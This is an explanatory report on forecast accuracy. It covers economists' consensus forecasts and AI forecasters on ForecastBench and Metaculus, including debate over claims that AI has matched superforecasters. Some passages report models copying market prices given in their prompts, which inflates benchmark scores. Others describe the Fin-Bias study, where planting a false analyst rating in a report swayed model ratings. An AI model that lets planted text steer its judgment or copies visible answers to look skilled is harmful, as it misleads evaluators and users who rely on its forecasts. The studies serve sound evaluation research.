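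Some of An and colleagues' results suggest that forecasters were slow to use new evidence. They compared forecast revisions between October and April with revisions between April and the following October. An efficient forecast already reflects all the available evidence, so one revision shouldn't predict the next. In the private consensus, a cut of 1 point in the earlier period was followed, on average, by a further cut of 0.35 points in the later one. The figure for the IMF was 0.21. Extending the latest revision could therefore have improved the April forecast. The relationship disappeared in recession years, when forecasters revised their numbers much faster, although still too late to avoid large errors.

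A consensus forecast can lag behind the evidence without herding or anchoring, so gradual revisions don't prove that any individual forecaster was slow. Clements noted that errors in an average forecast can be predictable even when every forecaster is rational, because each responds to only part of the evidence, as in the earlier coin example.

An and colleagues considered three explanations for why forecasters miss recessions. Forecasters may lack the information to predict them, lack a reason to predict them, or be too slow to give up their earlier views. The researchers didn't settle the question, but they tested two simpler ideas. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis barely changed the results, so sudden crises don't fully explain the misses. Forecasters also missed booms, and even in December of a boom year their forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. An and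 colleagues took this as some support for the view that forecasters lacked information. Fear of embarrassment over a false recession call would not by itself explain the missed booms.

The individual forecasts varied far more than the average did. According to Rülke and colleagues, forecasts made in February 2009 ranged from −3.1% to 2.1% for US growth and from −3.5% to 2.5% for UK growth. An and colleagues used figures showing that US output fell by 2.8% that year and UK output by 4.3%. At least one US forecaster was within about 0.3 points of the outcome, while everyone in the UK survey was too optimistic.

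### Finance chiefs and professional forecasters

If similar data and methods lead economists to make the same mistakes, a more varied crowd might do better. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd?* (2026), Weitz and three colleagues at the Atlanta Fed compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters with the CFO Survey, which asks companies' finance chiefs about the economy and their own firms. Both surveys ask for a single growth forecast and for the probabilities of different growth rates.

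The finance chiefs disagreed with one another about three times as much as the professional forecasters did, and their individual errors were larger. Yet the two groups' consensus forecasts were similar and about equally accurate. Much of each finance chief's error was specific to that person, and averaging removed it.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose events that nobody foresaw give every professional forecaster and every finance chief the same error of 1 point. Professionals also have individual errors of 1 point, and finance chiefs have individual errors of 3 points. The Richmond Fed's *Data & Results* (2026) reports growth forecasts from 469 firms in the third quarter of 2026, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters had 32 participants that quarter.

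| Group | Typical error of one person | Typical error of the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 32 professional forecasters | 1.41 | 1.02 |
| 469 finance chiefs | 3.16 | 1.01 |

The finance chiefs are individually much worse forecasters, but there are so many of them that nearly all of their individual error cancels. Neither group's consensus can get below the shared error of 1 point.

The researchers measured this limit by drawing crowds of different sizes from the responses to the same quarter's survey. They estimated an elasticity of consensus error to crowd size of −0.17, so doubling the crowd reduced the error by about 11%. If individual errors had been independent, the typical consensus error would have been inversely proportional to the square root of the crowd size, and doubling the crowd would have reduced it by 29%. Much of the error must therefore be shared, and the researchers conclude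 that shared errors limit the accuracy of the consensus, however large the crowd.

The similar accuracy of the two groups is good evidence that the professionals' consensus isn't an accident of one small panel, though both groups could still miss the same recession. The similarity also shows why closeness to a consensus is a poor measure of what one person contributes. A typical finance chief would score poorly against the professional median, but several hundred of them together forecast just as well as the professionals.

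### What a model would learn before a recession

Suppose a model has evidence that a country has a 50% chance of recession next year. Output will fall by 3% in a recession and grow by 3% otherwise. The model's best single forecast is zero growth, while the consensus is still 3%, roughly where it usually was in the April before a recession. The table shows average squared error, so lower is better.

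| Forecast | Scored against the consensus | Scored against outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (uses the evidence) | 9 | 9 |
| 3% (copies the consensus) | 0 | 18 |

Using the evidence halves the squared error against outcomes. Training the model to match the consensus would teach it to ignore that evidence and forecast 3%.

In the data from An and colleagues, a model that perfectly matched the private consensus each April for the following year would have predicted falling output in 13 of 1,306 country-years, or 1%, although output fell in 12%. Eight of those 13 predictions would have been false alarms. The model would also have learned to cut its forecasts in steps, as the consensus did. By October of the recession year it would have predicted 118 of the 153 recessions and looked much more capable, but most of the year's damage had already happened by then.

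Checking forecasts against outcomes would be a slow way to identify a model that copies the consensus, because most years aren't recessions. Between 1992 and 2014, US output fell over a full calendar year only twice, in 2008 and 2009. An evaluator who tested a model on those 23 years would have two chances to see whether it predicted a fall in output, both from the same financial crisis.

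## Do AI forecasters copy the forecasts they can see?

Some AI forecasters copy a consensus that appears in their prompt. The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, whose forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. A consensus can also reach a model through web search, commentary in its training data, or other models' forecasts that a developer combines with its own model's. Researchers know less about these routes because they can rarely tell which numbers a model relied on. But they have found that models from different companies tend to make similar forecasts, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

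### A market price in the prompt

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that several models, including GPT-4.5, were copying the market or crowd forecasts in their prompts. They were explaining why GPT-4.5 led all models on market questions even though several newer models had joined the benchmark since its release in February. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact forecast it was shown on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from that forecast was half a percentage point.

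The correlation alone is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. According to Dominus, about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster would agree with the market on most of those. The 26 exact matches are harder to explain without copying.

Copying also made progress look slower, because a model that copies the market price can't become more accurate than that price, however much its own ability improves. The best Brier scores on market questions improved by about 0.015 a year when models could see the price, compared with 0.036 a year when they couldn't.

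The price shown to the models was typically ten days old by the time forecasts were due, so a model with web access could have done better by looking up the current price than by copying the shown one. On 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus calculated a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.084 for the shown price and 0.077 for the price on the due date.

### The same models with and without the price

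ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price shown and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs from 30 runs. The results use the Brier Index, on which always answering 50% scores 50. The last column converts the index back to a Brier score, for which lower is better.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Models without the shown price | 51.5 | 0.24 |
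| The same models with the shown price | 68.1 | 0.10 |
| Submitting the shown price unchanged | 70.9 | 0.08 |

Seeing the market price improved 29 of the 30 runs. The models beat a forecaster who always answers 50% by 18.1 points with the price and by only 1.5 points without it. They adjusted the price rather than simply copying it, and on average their adjustments made it less accurate.

The comparison shows that most of the models' score came from the market price, but it doesn't prove that they copied the price. They had no access to the news, so the price was their only source of recent information about each question. A person who had missed months of news would also forecast much better after seeing a market price.

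Stronger systems also receive the market price. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compares a web-searching forecaster with three leading ForecastBench systems: Cassi, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B. All four had the crowd estimate in their prompts for market questions. The superforecasters in ForecastBench also saw the price, and Dominus quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

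### Showing a model the crowd's answer after its own

In the winter of 2023–24, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models at the time, to forecast 31 Metaculus questions (*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, 2024). They then told each model the human median and invited it to revise its forecast. The prompt explained that individual forecasters rarely beat the crowd but that crowds are sometimes wrong. The table gives average Brier scores.

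| Model | First forecast | After seeing the human median | Simple average of first forecast and human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models improved, but neither did as well as a simple average of its first forecast and the human median, even though the models could choose how far to trust the crowd on each question. The differences were statistically significant.

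The models revised their forecasts more when they started further from the human median, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87 between the initial gap and the size of the revision. This suggests they took the crowd's forecast into account without copying it outright. Schoenegger and colleagues could not rule out that the models were simply doing what the prompt seemed to expect.

### Planting a false forecast

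A more direct way to measure a number's influence is to change it and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Suppose a model forecasts 50% when its prompt gives the crowd's forecast as 40%, and 58% when the prompt gives it as 60%. Its forecast moved 8 points in response to a 20-point change, so the model gives the crowd's forecast a weight of 0.4.

Moving toward a visible forecast is a sign of anchoring only if the model moves further than the forecast's apparent reliability justifies. A model with no reason to doubt a crowd forecast should move toward it, even if the experimenter made it up.

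Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, planted false ratings in individual stock analysts' reports, not false crowd forecasts. They collected 8,868 reports, each opening with a sentence that rated a company bullish, neutral or bearish. Language models read the original report, the report without its opening sentence, or the report with a false rating in that sentence, and then gave their own rating. The table shows how often three of the models matched the analyst's rating or the planted one.

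| Model | Matched the real rating, opening sentence removed | Matched the real rating, sentence included | Matched the false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |

When the rating was missing, GPT-5.1 disagreed with the analyst on 12.6% of reports. The false rating always differed from the real one, so without seeing it GPT-5.1 could have matched it at most 12.6% of the time. When shown the false rating, GPT-5.1 matched it 33.5% of the time, so one false sentence changed at least a fifth of its answers. The share of answers that matched the false rating ranged from 11% to 60% across all the models and averaged 38%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

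The analysts' ratings were poor predictions of later stock returns. They were right about 33% of the time, while always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time. Following the ratings hardly reduced the models' accuracy, because the models were no better than the analysts. GPT-5.1 was right on 33.0% of reports with the real rating and 33.6% without it. A market price is usually much better evidence than one analyst's opinion, so models may respond differently to a planted price.

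How an evaluator asks for a forecast can also pull the forecast toward the consensus. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, asked 13 freely available models to predict companies' next-quarter earnings per share from their latest quarterly filings. The prompt always included the analysts' consensus. In one version the model gave its own number, and in the other it gave an adjustment to the consensus, which it was told to keep close to zero unless the filing contained strong evidence.

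Asking the models for an adjustment raised the share of forecasts within the range of the analysts' forecasts from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it increased the average error against reported earnings. An evaluator who judged the models by how closely they matched analysts would have preferred the less accurate version.

The size of the loss is uncertain. The average error rose by 10.8 per share, but the prompt limited adjustments to 3 in either direction, so a few extreme cases probably account for much of the increase. The proportion of forecasts that beat the median analyst barely changed, while the proportion that beat the best analyst fell by 7.4 percentage points.

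Models also anchor on numbers in tasks other than forecasting. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which a high or low starting number shifted the estimates of ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In these experiments, changing the prompt had limited success in preventing the shift.

### Prices found by searching

Bastani and colleagues warned that as models become more capable, they could find the relevant prediction markets without being told to, even when their prompts don't include the market price. ForecastBench's comparison between models that are given the price and models that aren't would then be less clear.

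Some anonymous entries on ForecastBench make forecasts very close to market prices. Dominus found that 67% of forecasts from an entry called red-lizard and 58% from one called blue-turtle were within half a percentage point of the market price. Their developers haven't published their prompts. The systems may have copied the price they were shown, looked up a newer one, or reached similar numbers by their own reasoning, and Dominus warns against treating the resemblance as proof of copying. At least one AI, in a test on Federal Reserve decisions, reported relying on market trackers.

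Developers mostly design backtest safeguards to hide the outcome. Murphy filtered search results by date, used another model to remove pages with later information, and blocked the web pages that the questions linked to. A check on part of the results flagged later information in 1.5% of the pages the forecaster saw. But a market price published before the forecast date is not leakage, so a news article that quotes one would pass a date filter. The check looked for later information, so it can't show how often the forecaster found a market price.

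### Commentary in the training data

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with Metaculus users to look for signs that the models had learned a crowd's biases from their training data. None of the models could search the web.

Spiro sorted 259 resolved questions into five subjects and calculated how much the models and the users overestimated or underestimated the chance of events in each. For questions that resolved before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.87. Both groups, for example, overestimated the chance of technology events by about 25 percentage points. Few people could have consulted a chatbot then, so Spiro concluded that the models had inherited human biases from their training data.

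This evidence is only suggestive. The correlation uses just five subjects, and the human figure for technology uses only 16 questions. Spiro also measured both sets of errors against actual outcomes. If unusually few technology events happened in the sample, the models and the users would both look too optimistic, even if neither had influenced the other.

Models could also influence the crowd's forecasts. Spiro studied 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, and compared the community prediction from before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. Community predictions tended to move toward what the models would later forecast, but this could be explained by both moving closer to the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no significant effect from the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it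 estimated, so it can't rule one out. If people do come to rely on chatbots for their forecasts, scoring a model against the crowd will partly mean scoring it against other models.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Spiro also asked the three models to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions and calculated each model's error, the forecast minus the outcome. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably learned in training.

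When k forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, the benefit of averaging their forecasts is the same as averaging this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above 1.3, so on this measure consulting three models is little better than consulting one.

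However, part of the correlation comes from the way Spiro measured errors. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently pick numbers around 50%, typically 15 points above or below it. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.92, because both forecasters are about 50 points too low whenever an event happens and about 50 points too high whenever it doesn't. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't show by itself that the models reason alike. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among members of human crowds, but those may not have been measured against yes/no outcomes.

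Other evidence avoids this problem. All three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. In another part of the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, the 12 older models forecast a 57% chance of "yes" on average, but only 45% of the questions resolved "yes".

Researchers can also compare models' forecasts with one another, without using outcomes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compares five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The forecasts of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were very similar. Grok 4 and a version of gpt-oss-120b that the researchers' company, Mantic, had trained on forecasting questions differed more from the others. The prompts included research material collected in advance, so some of the similarity may come from reading the same sources.

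Models' forecasts may be most alike on questions that none of them can answer from memory. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares four Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on events from Polymarket. The average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.42 for events before the models' training data ended and 0.62 for later events. Among the Claude models, it rose from 0.53 to 0.75. The models may rely on the same base rates when they don't know what happened. Their squared errors also depend on the same outcomes, so the rise in correlation is more informative than its level. The later events may also have differed in other ways.

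### Why agreement between models is weak confirmation

Suppose three models each answer yes/no questions correctly 70% of the time, "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and all three answer "yes" to the same question. How much their agreement should reassure a user depends on how the models are related.

| Relationship between the models | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|
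| Independent | 93% |
| Give one shared answer half of the time, otherwise independent | 76% |
| Always give the same answer | 70% |

If the models always give the same answer, the second and third add nothing to the first. Even if they share an answer only half the time, most of the benefit of agreement disappears.

In one of Murphy's examples, five runs of the same model forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, which it didn't. One run noticed that the site used fixed map images that might take years to update, and it forecast 28%. The other four missed this and averaged about 64%, so the combined forecast was 57%. Their similar answers came from the same oversight and outweighed the run that had found the important fact.

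Combining forecasts helps only when they differ. The squared error of the combined forecast is the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from the combined forecast. Suppose three models forecast 60%, 70% and 80% for an event that happens. Their average Brier score is 0.097, while their combined forecast of 70% scores 0.090. If all three had forecast 70%, combining them would not have improved the score.

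Aitchison and colleagues measured how much each of their models added to the best combination of five forecasts. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the combination's Metaculus Baseline score by 1.7 points. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the other could replace it. The researchers gave no confidence intervals and considered the order of the models more reliable than the exact gains.

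Some developers instead give the separate attempts to a final model, which makes its own forecast. In one method, from *AIA Forecaster*, the final model sees the reasoning behind each attempt but not the probabilities, so it has no list of numbers to copy. Murphy tried this method on ForecastBench questions and found that it did worse than a simple average of the attempts' probabilities.

### Shouldn't a good forecaster use the price?

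A market price summarizes information from many people, so ignoring it would usually mean discarding the best evidence available. Superforecasters use prices too and are still respected for their judgment, so it may seem unfair to criticize a model for doing the same.

Copying a better forecast improves accuracy. In Spiro's study the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models, so any of those models would have done better by copying the community. Market prices are most useful when the market is confident. In *TimeSeek* (2026), when a Claude model disagreed with the market by more than 20 points, Claude beat the market in only 19.8% of cases where the price was close to certainty, but in 80.9% of cases where it was near a toss-up. The samples were small, at 81 and 68 cases, but they suggest that a model should follow a confident market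 and rely more on its own judgment when the market is unsure.

The most accurate forecast may combine the AI's forecast with the market price. On questions from heavily traded markets, *AIA Forecaster* was less accurate than the price, but the best combination gave the system about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone.

A model's score when it can see the market price is a poor guide to how well it would forecast without one, and many of the questions people care about have no market. A company may want to know whether a supplier will deliver on time, or a charity whether a local conflict will close a road it depends on. For ForecastBench's baseline models, the score of 51.5 without the price is a better guide to performance on such questions than the score of 68.1 with it. A model that could search the web would probably do better than 51.5, but measuring how much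 better would require a test without the price.

In Murphy's results, neither Grok 4.20 nor Foresight-32B differed significantly from the market price on market questions. ForecastBench's other questions come from data series and have no price. On those, Grok beat a simple baseline built from past frequencies by 4.7 Brier Index points, while Foresight scored 2.3 points below it, a gap small enough to be chance. The two systems answered different sets of questions, so they can't be ranked directly against each other. An evaluator who looked only at the market questions would have seen no sign that Grok could beat a simple baseline without a price to follow.

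## Does matching the superforecasters' score show independent skill?

Matching the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench doesn't show independent skill, because the benchmark gives both humans and AI systems the market price. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. In August Dominus compared every entry with the market price. Only the leading AI system and the superforecasters clearly beat the price, and neither lead remained statistically significant after correcting for testing 527 entries at once. In Metaculus's comparison, the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts, and the best bots have nearly caught up there too.

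### The parity claim

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* on July 16, 2026, shortly after the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that "AI superforecasters are here." The institute based its claim on the tournament leaderboard, where developers may use web search, extra data, specially trained models or several models at once. The highest-ranked AI system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters the results and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and makes the final forecast.

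For each leading system, the institute calculated a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None was below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the institute called these systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The superforecaster median was still in the top row of the table the institute posted that day, which *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces.

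On market questions, Cassi and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecaster median. The institute considered this important because market questions often need judgment about one-off events. Success on dataset questions depends mostly on looking up figures and working out base rates, which language models do well. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on those questions in May.

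AI forecasters matched the superforecasters' score sooner than the institute had expected. In March, Kučinskas and colleagues had projected from past progress that this would happen in May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

The institute's post also listed reasons for caution. The superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The rankings may shift as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, which is more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

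Rankings have shifted before on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which scores only dataset questions and shows new entries after about ten days, compared with 50 days for the tournament board. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters, but by mid-April three of them had fallen below, as Good Judgment pointed out. By July, 17 entries on the preliminary board ranked above the superforecasters.

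### How the tournament board scores forecasts

The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions. A group of 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, while some AI entries have answered more than 3,000 market questions from many later rounds. Raw Brier scores would favor whoever got the easier questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. Dominus worked out the details of this adjustment from the benchmark's public code.

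The difficulty of a market question is measured by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose forecaster A gives 60% to an event that the market puts at 50%, forecaster B gives 95% to an event that the market also puts at 95%, and both events happen. A's squared error is 0.16, which is 0.09 lower than the market's. B's is much lower, at 0.0025, but it is the same as the market's.

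An entry's market score takes four steps:

1. Subtract the squared error of the due-date price from the squared error of each forecast.
2. Average the results. A forecaster who did exactly as well as the price gets 0, and a negative number means that the forecaster beat it.
3. Add the price's average squared error over all resolved market questions, which was 0.0769 on August 11, 2026.
4. Convert the sum to the Brier Index, on which higher is better.

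The table shows the scores on that date for the two leaders and for two hypothetical copiers.

| Forecaster | Squared error relative to the due-date price | After adding 0.0769 | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | 0.0549 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | 0.0596 | 75.6 |
| Copier of the price on the due date | 0 | 0.0769 | 72.3 |
| Copier of the price in the prompt | +0.0076 | 0.0845 | 70.9 |

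The price in the prompt does worse because it is older. Dominus calls its score of 70.93 the "copier line" and treats it as the zero point for market questions, since a forecaster can get that score by copying the price.

However, the number added in step 3 rose by more than a third between April and August, as questions that the market had found harder were resolved. Over those four months, the superforecasters' published market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. A score of 70.93 is therefore the right comparison only for August 11.

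This also affects a calculation Good Judgment published in April, which found that the best AI's error rate on market questions was about 50% higher than the superforecasters' (0.059 against 0.039). Both error rates include the number added in step 3. With August's number instead, the AI's error rate would be about 33% higher for the same forecasts.

Dataset questions have no market price to use as a measure of difficulty, so the institute estimates how hard each question was from how all the forecasters did on it, adjusting for each forecaster's skill. The overall score is the unweighted average of the dataset score and the market score. The superforecasters have 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as each dataset question.

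### What a statistical tie can show

A p-value of 0.41 means the institute found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that there isn't one. With few questions, a statistical test can fail to distinguish forecasters of quite different ability.

Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions was 0.0047, and the intervals that Dominus calculated imply a standard error of about 0.012 if the two sets of questions are independent. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.029 in Cassi's favor to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favor. The superforecasters' lead over the market price was only 0.017, so the comparison is too imprecise to distinguish a system that shares their advantage over the market from one that has none.

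An entry could also tie the superforecasters overall without independent skill on market questions. If it submitted each market's price on the due date, it would score 72.3 on those questions against the superforecasters' 75.6. It would then tie them overall if it beat them by 3.3 points on dataset questions. Cassi's market score is too high to fit this description, but an overall tie doesn't rule it out for other systems.

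### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared eight days after the parity announcement. Although the company sells human forecasts, its objections deserve an answer.

Good Judgment's main complaint was that the institute had compared AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts fixed in July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas the company's own forecasters discuss questions and revise their forecasts. In April, Good Judgment had said that, as far as it understood, about eight superforecasters answered each question, while even its smallest commissions use at least 16.

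Panel size alone probably matters little. If each superforecaster has an error of about 12 percentage points, averaging 16 of them instead of eight improves the Brier score by only about 0.0009, a small fraction of their lead over the market. Discussion could matter more. Letting superforecasters update their forecasts would also help, but the comparison would then be unfair unless the AI systems could update too. The 2024 score is best understood as that of a small panel that answered once, and superforecasters may do better under better conditions.

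Good Judgment also questioned whether the market questions test judgment about new situations. The institute's examples included whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can use past statistics to answer both, much as with a dataset question.

Finally, the company objected that the institute had not examined whether the top systems were copying market prices. The institute had reported GPT-4.5's copying nine months earlier but did not mention it in the July post. The company was right to raise the question, but it did not show that Cassi or any other leading system copies market prices.

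Good Judgment described a *Financial Times* backtest, with controls against leakage, that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market. Its explanation for one forecast described heavy reliance on market-based trackers, and its explanation for another listed a futures-based tool and Polymarket as starting points. A system that follows the market so closely will usually score about the same as the market.

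The company added that superforecasters had beaten the market. Before the September 2025 meeting they were certain of a cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast briefly fell below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but if the market was at 92%, forecasting 100% instead improved the Brier score on that question by only 0.0064, and a merely overconfident forecaster would have gained as much. The company's broader claim that an AI anchored to market trackers can't resist a market overreaction goes too far, because a system can start from a market price and still move away from it.

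### Comparing every entry with the price

Dominus tested whether each entry beat the market price, which the institute's comparison with the superforecasters did not test. The analysis covers 527 entries, excluding reference models, that had at least 50 resolved market questions on August 11, 2026. For each entry, Dominus drew 2,000 random samples from its questions, allowing repeats, and recalculated its average score relative to the due-date price each time. An entry counted as significantly worse than the price if its score was worse in nearly all samples.

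By this test, 437 of the 527 entries were significantly worse than the market price. Of the other 90, two were significantly better, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017). Even if none of the 90 had a real edge, about two would be expected to beat the price significantly by chance.

Dominus then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the results declared significant. For an entry to be the only one to pass, its p-value would have to be below 0.05 divided by 527, or about 0.0001. After the correction, no entry was significantly better than the price, and 442 were significantly worse. Those 442 are five more than without the correction, because its threshold becomes looser when most of the results are significant.

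Someone may still have beaten the market. The superforecasters' lead is only about twice its standard error, and they would have needed roughly 200 resolved questions instead of 57 for the same lead to pass on its own. The sampling method was also too coarse for any single entry to pass, however good, because the smallest possible p-value with 2,000 samples is 0.0005. That limit didn't change the result, since Cassi's p-value was eight times the smallest possible.

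Dominus writes under a pseudonym, but published the code and explained how to recompute the figures, which are consistent with other published numbers. The formula reproduces the superforecasters' official score of 75.6, and the number added in step 3 is almost the same whether one works backward from the leaderboard or averages the institute's daily files.

Dominus's headline wording, that 442 entries scored worse than the price they were "handed", needs correcting because the test used the due-date price, which is newer and more accurate than the price in the prompt. An entry that only matched the due-date price would have improved on the price in its prompt by 0.0076. Among the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 were at or below the copier line for the price in the prompt, and 239 were at or below the line for the due-date price. These counts don't allow for chance.

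For a model without web access, the price in the prompt is the right comparison. A system with web access can look up a newer price just before submitting, so the due-date price is a fairer test of what it adds. Dominus says that no one could reach the due-date line by copying. That is true of copying from the prompt, but a system with web access could copy from a live market.

Finally, the test treats every question as independent. If several questions depend on the same election or war, the calculated intervals are too narrow and the p-values for the two leaders are too small.

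### How strong are the two leads?

Dominus argues that an uncorrected test is fair for Cassi and the superforecasters because others had already singled them out. The institute named Cassi in July, and Good Judgment's reply named the superforecasters.

The institute recruited the superforecasters in 2024 as the human benchmark because of their earlier records, so their ForecastBench score played no part in choosing them. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083 on the 57 resolved questions, compared with 0.100 for the market price on the due date. This is reasonable evidence that they added information beyond the market price, although many of their questions had not yet resolved.

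The argument is weaker for Cassi. The institute named Cassi because of its high score on the same leaderboard, largely on the same questions that Dominus later tested. Choosing the best of several hundred entries and then testing it on the results that got it chosen will exaggerate its lead. Questions that resolved after the July announcement would provide a less biased test.

The superforecasters' mix of questions doesn't explain their lead. Their questions might have favored them, because Dominus found that the average entry did best relative to the market price when the price was close to 50%, where it is least informative. But reweighting their questions to match the whole pool changed their lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

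In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment later reported a similar lead for its forecasters, who had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races the day before the November election, against 0.101 for Polymarket. These figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where the race was too close to call, but a Republican win there would have widened the gap.

The result is weaker evidence than 16 independent questions would provide. In Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won all four. Those races account for about four-fifths of the lead. A general lean toward Democrats would have produced the same gain that night and a loss in a good year for Republicans. The company also scored the forecasts itself.

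### Professionals whose forecasts the bots can't see

ForecastBench showed everyone the market price. In FutureEval, Metaculus instead compares bots with professional forecasters and keeps the professionals' answers secret. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analyzed the January to April 2026 season, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions in a private tournament.

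The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, according to Metaculus. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period, so they could use any news that arrived after a professional's last update.

Metaculus then formed a team from each side. The professional team had all ten professionals, and the bot team had the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot couldn't qualify through good luck on the questions used for the comparison. Cassi was one of the ten bots. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

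The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the professionals give it 75%, and it happens, the bots score −22. If both teams give the same probability, the bots score 0. The table lists Wilson's figures for the six comparisons so far. The later figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

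| Season | Bot team's average score | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots gave, on average, about 18% less probability to the actual outcomes than the professionals did. By Summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3% (p = 0.935). The improvement between Spring and Summer was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784), unlike the jump from −20 to −1.

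The parity is between teams and depends on picking the strongest bots. A team of all 274 bots in the Summer season scored −12.08. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the Spring, and four did in the Summer. Individual rankings are noisier, because with so many bots some will do well or badly by luck.

Metaculus reported that in the Spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Greater confidence among the professionals can produce this pattern, because a logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The bots were behind on yes/no and multiple-choice questions and ahead on numerical ones, though only 27 questions were numerical.

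### What hiding the forecasts rules out

The Pro tournament was private, so the bots couldn't have narrowed their gap with the professionals in Spring 2026 by copying their forecasts. The small gap is therefore better evidence of ability than a tie on ForecastBench's market questions, where every forecaster received the market price.

But other forecasts of the same events were often public. One Spring question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, which financial analysts routinely estimate. Another asked whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March, a typical subject for a prediction market. Some numerical questions also appeared on the main Metaculus site. Metaculus gave its own bots the question, its background and a news summary, which can include market prices. Other developers built their own search tools, and some bots deliberately look up prediction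 markets.

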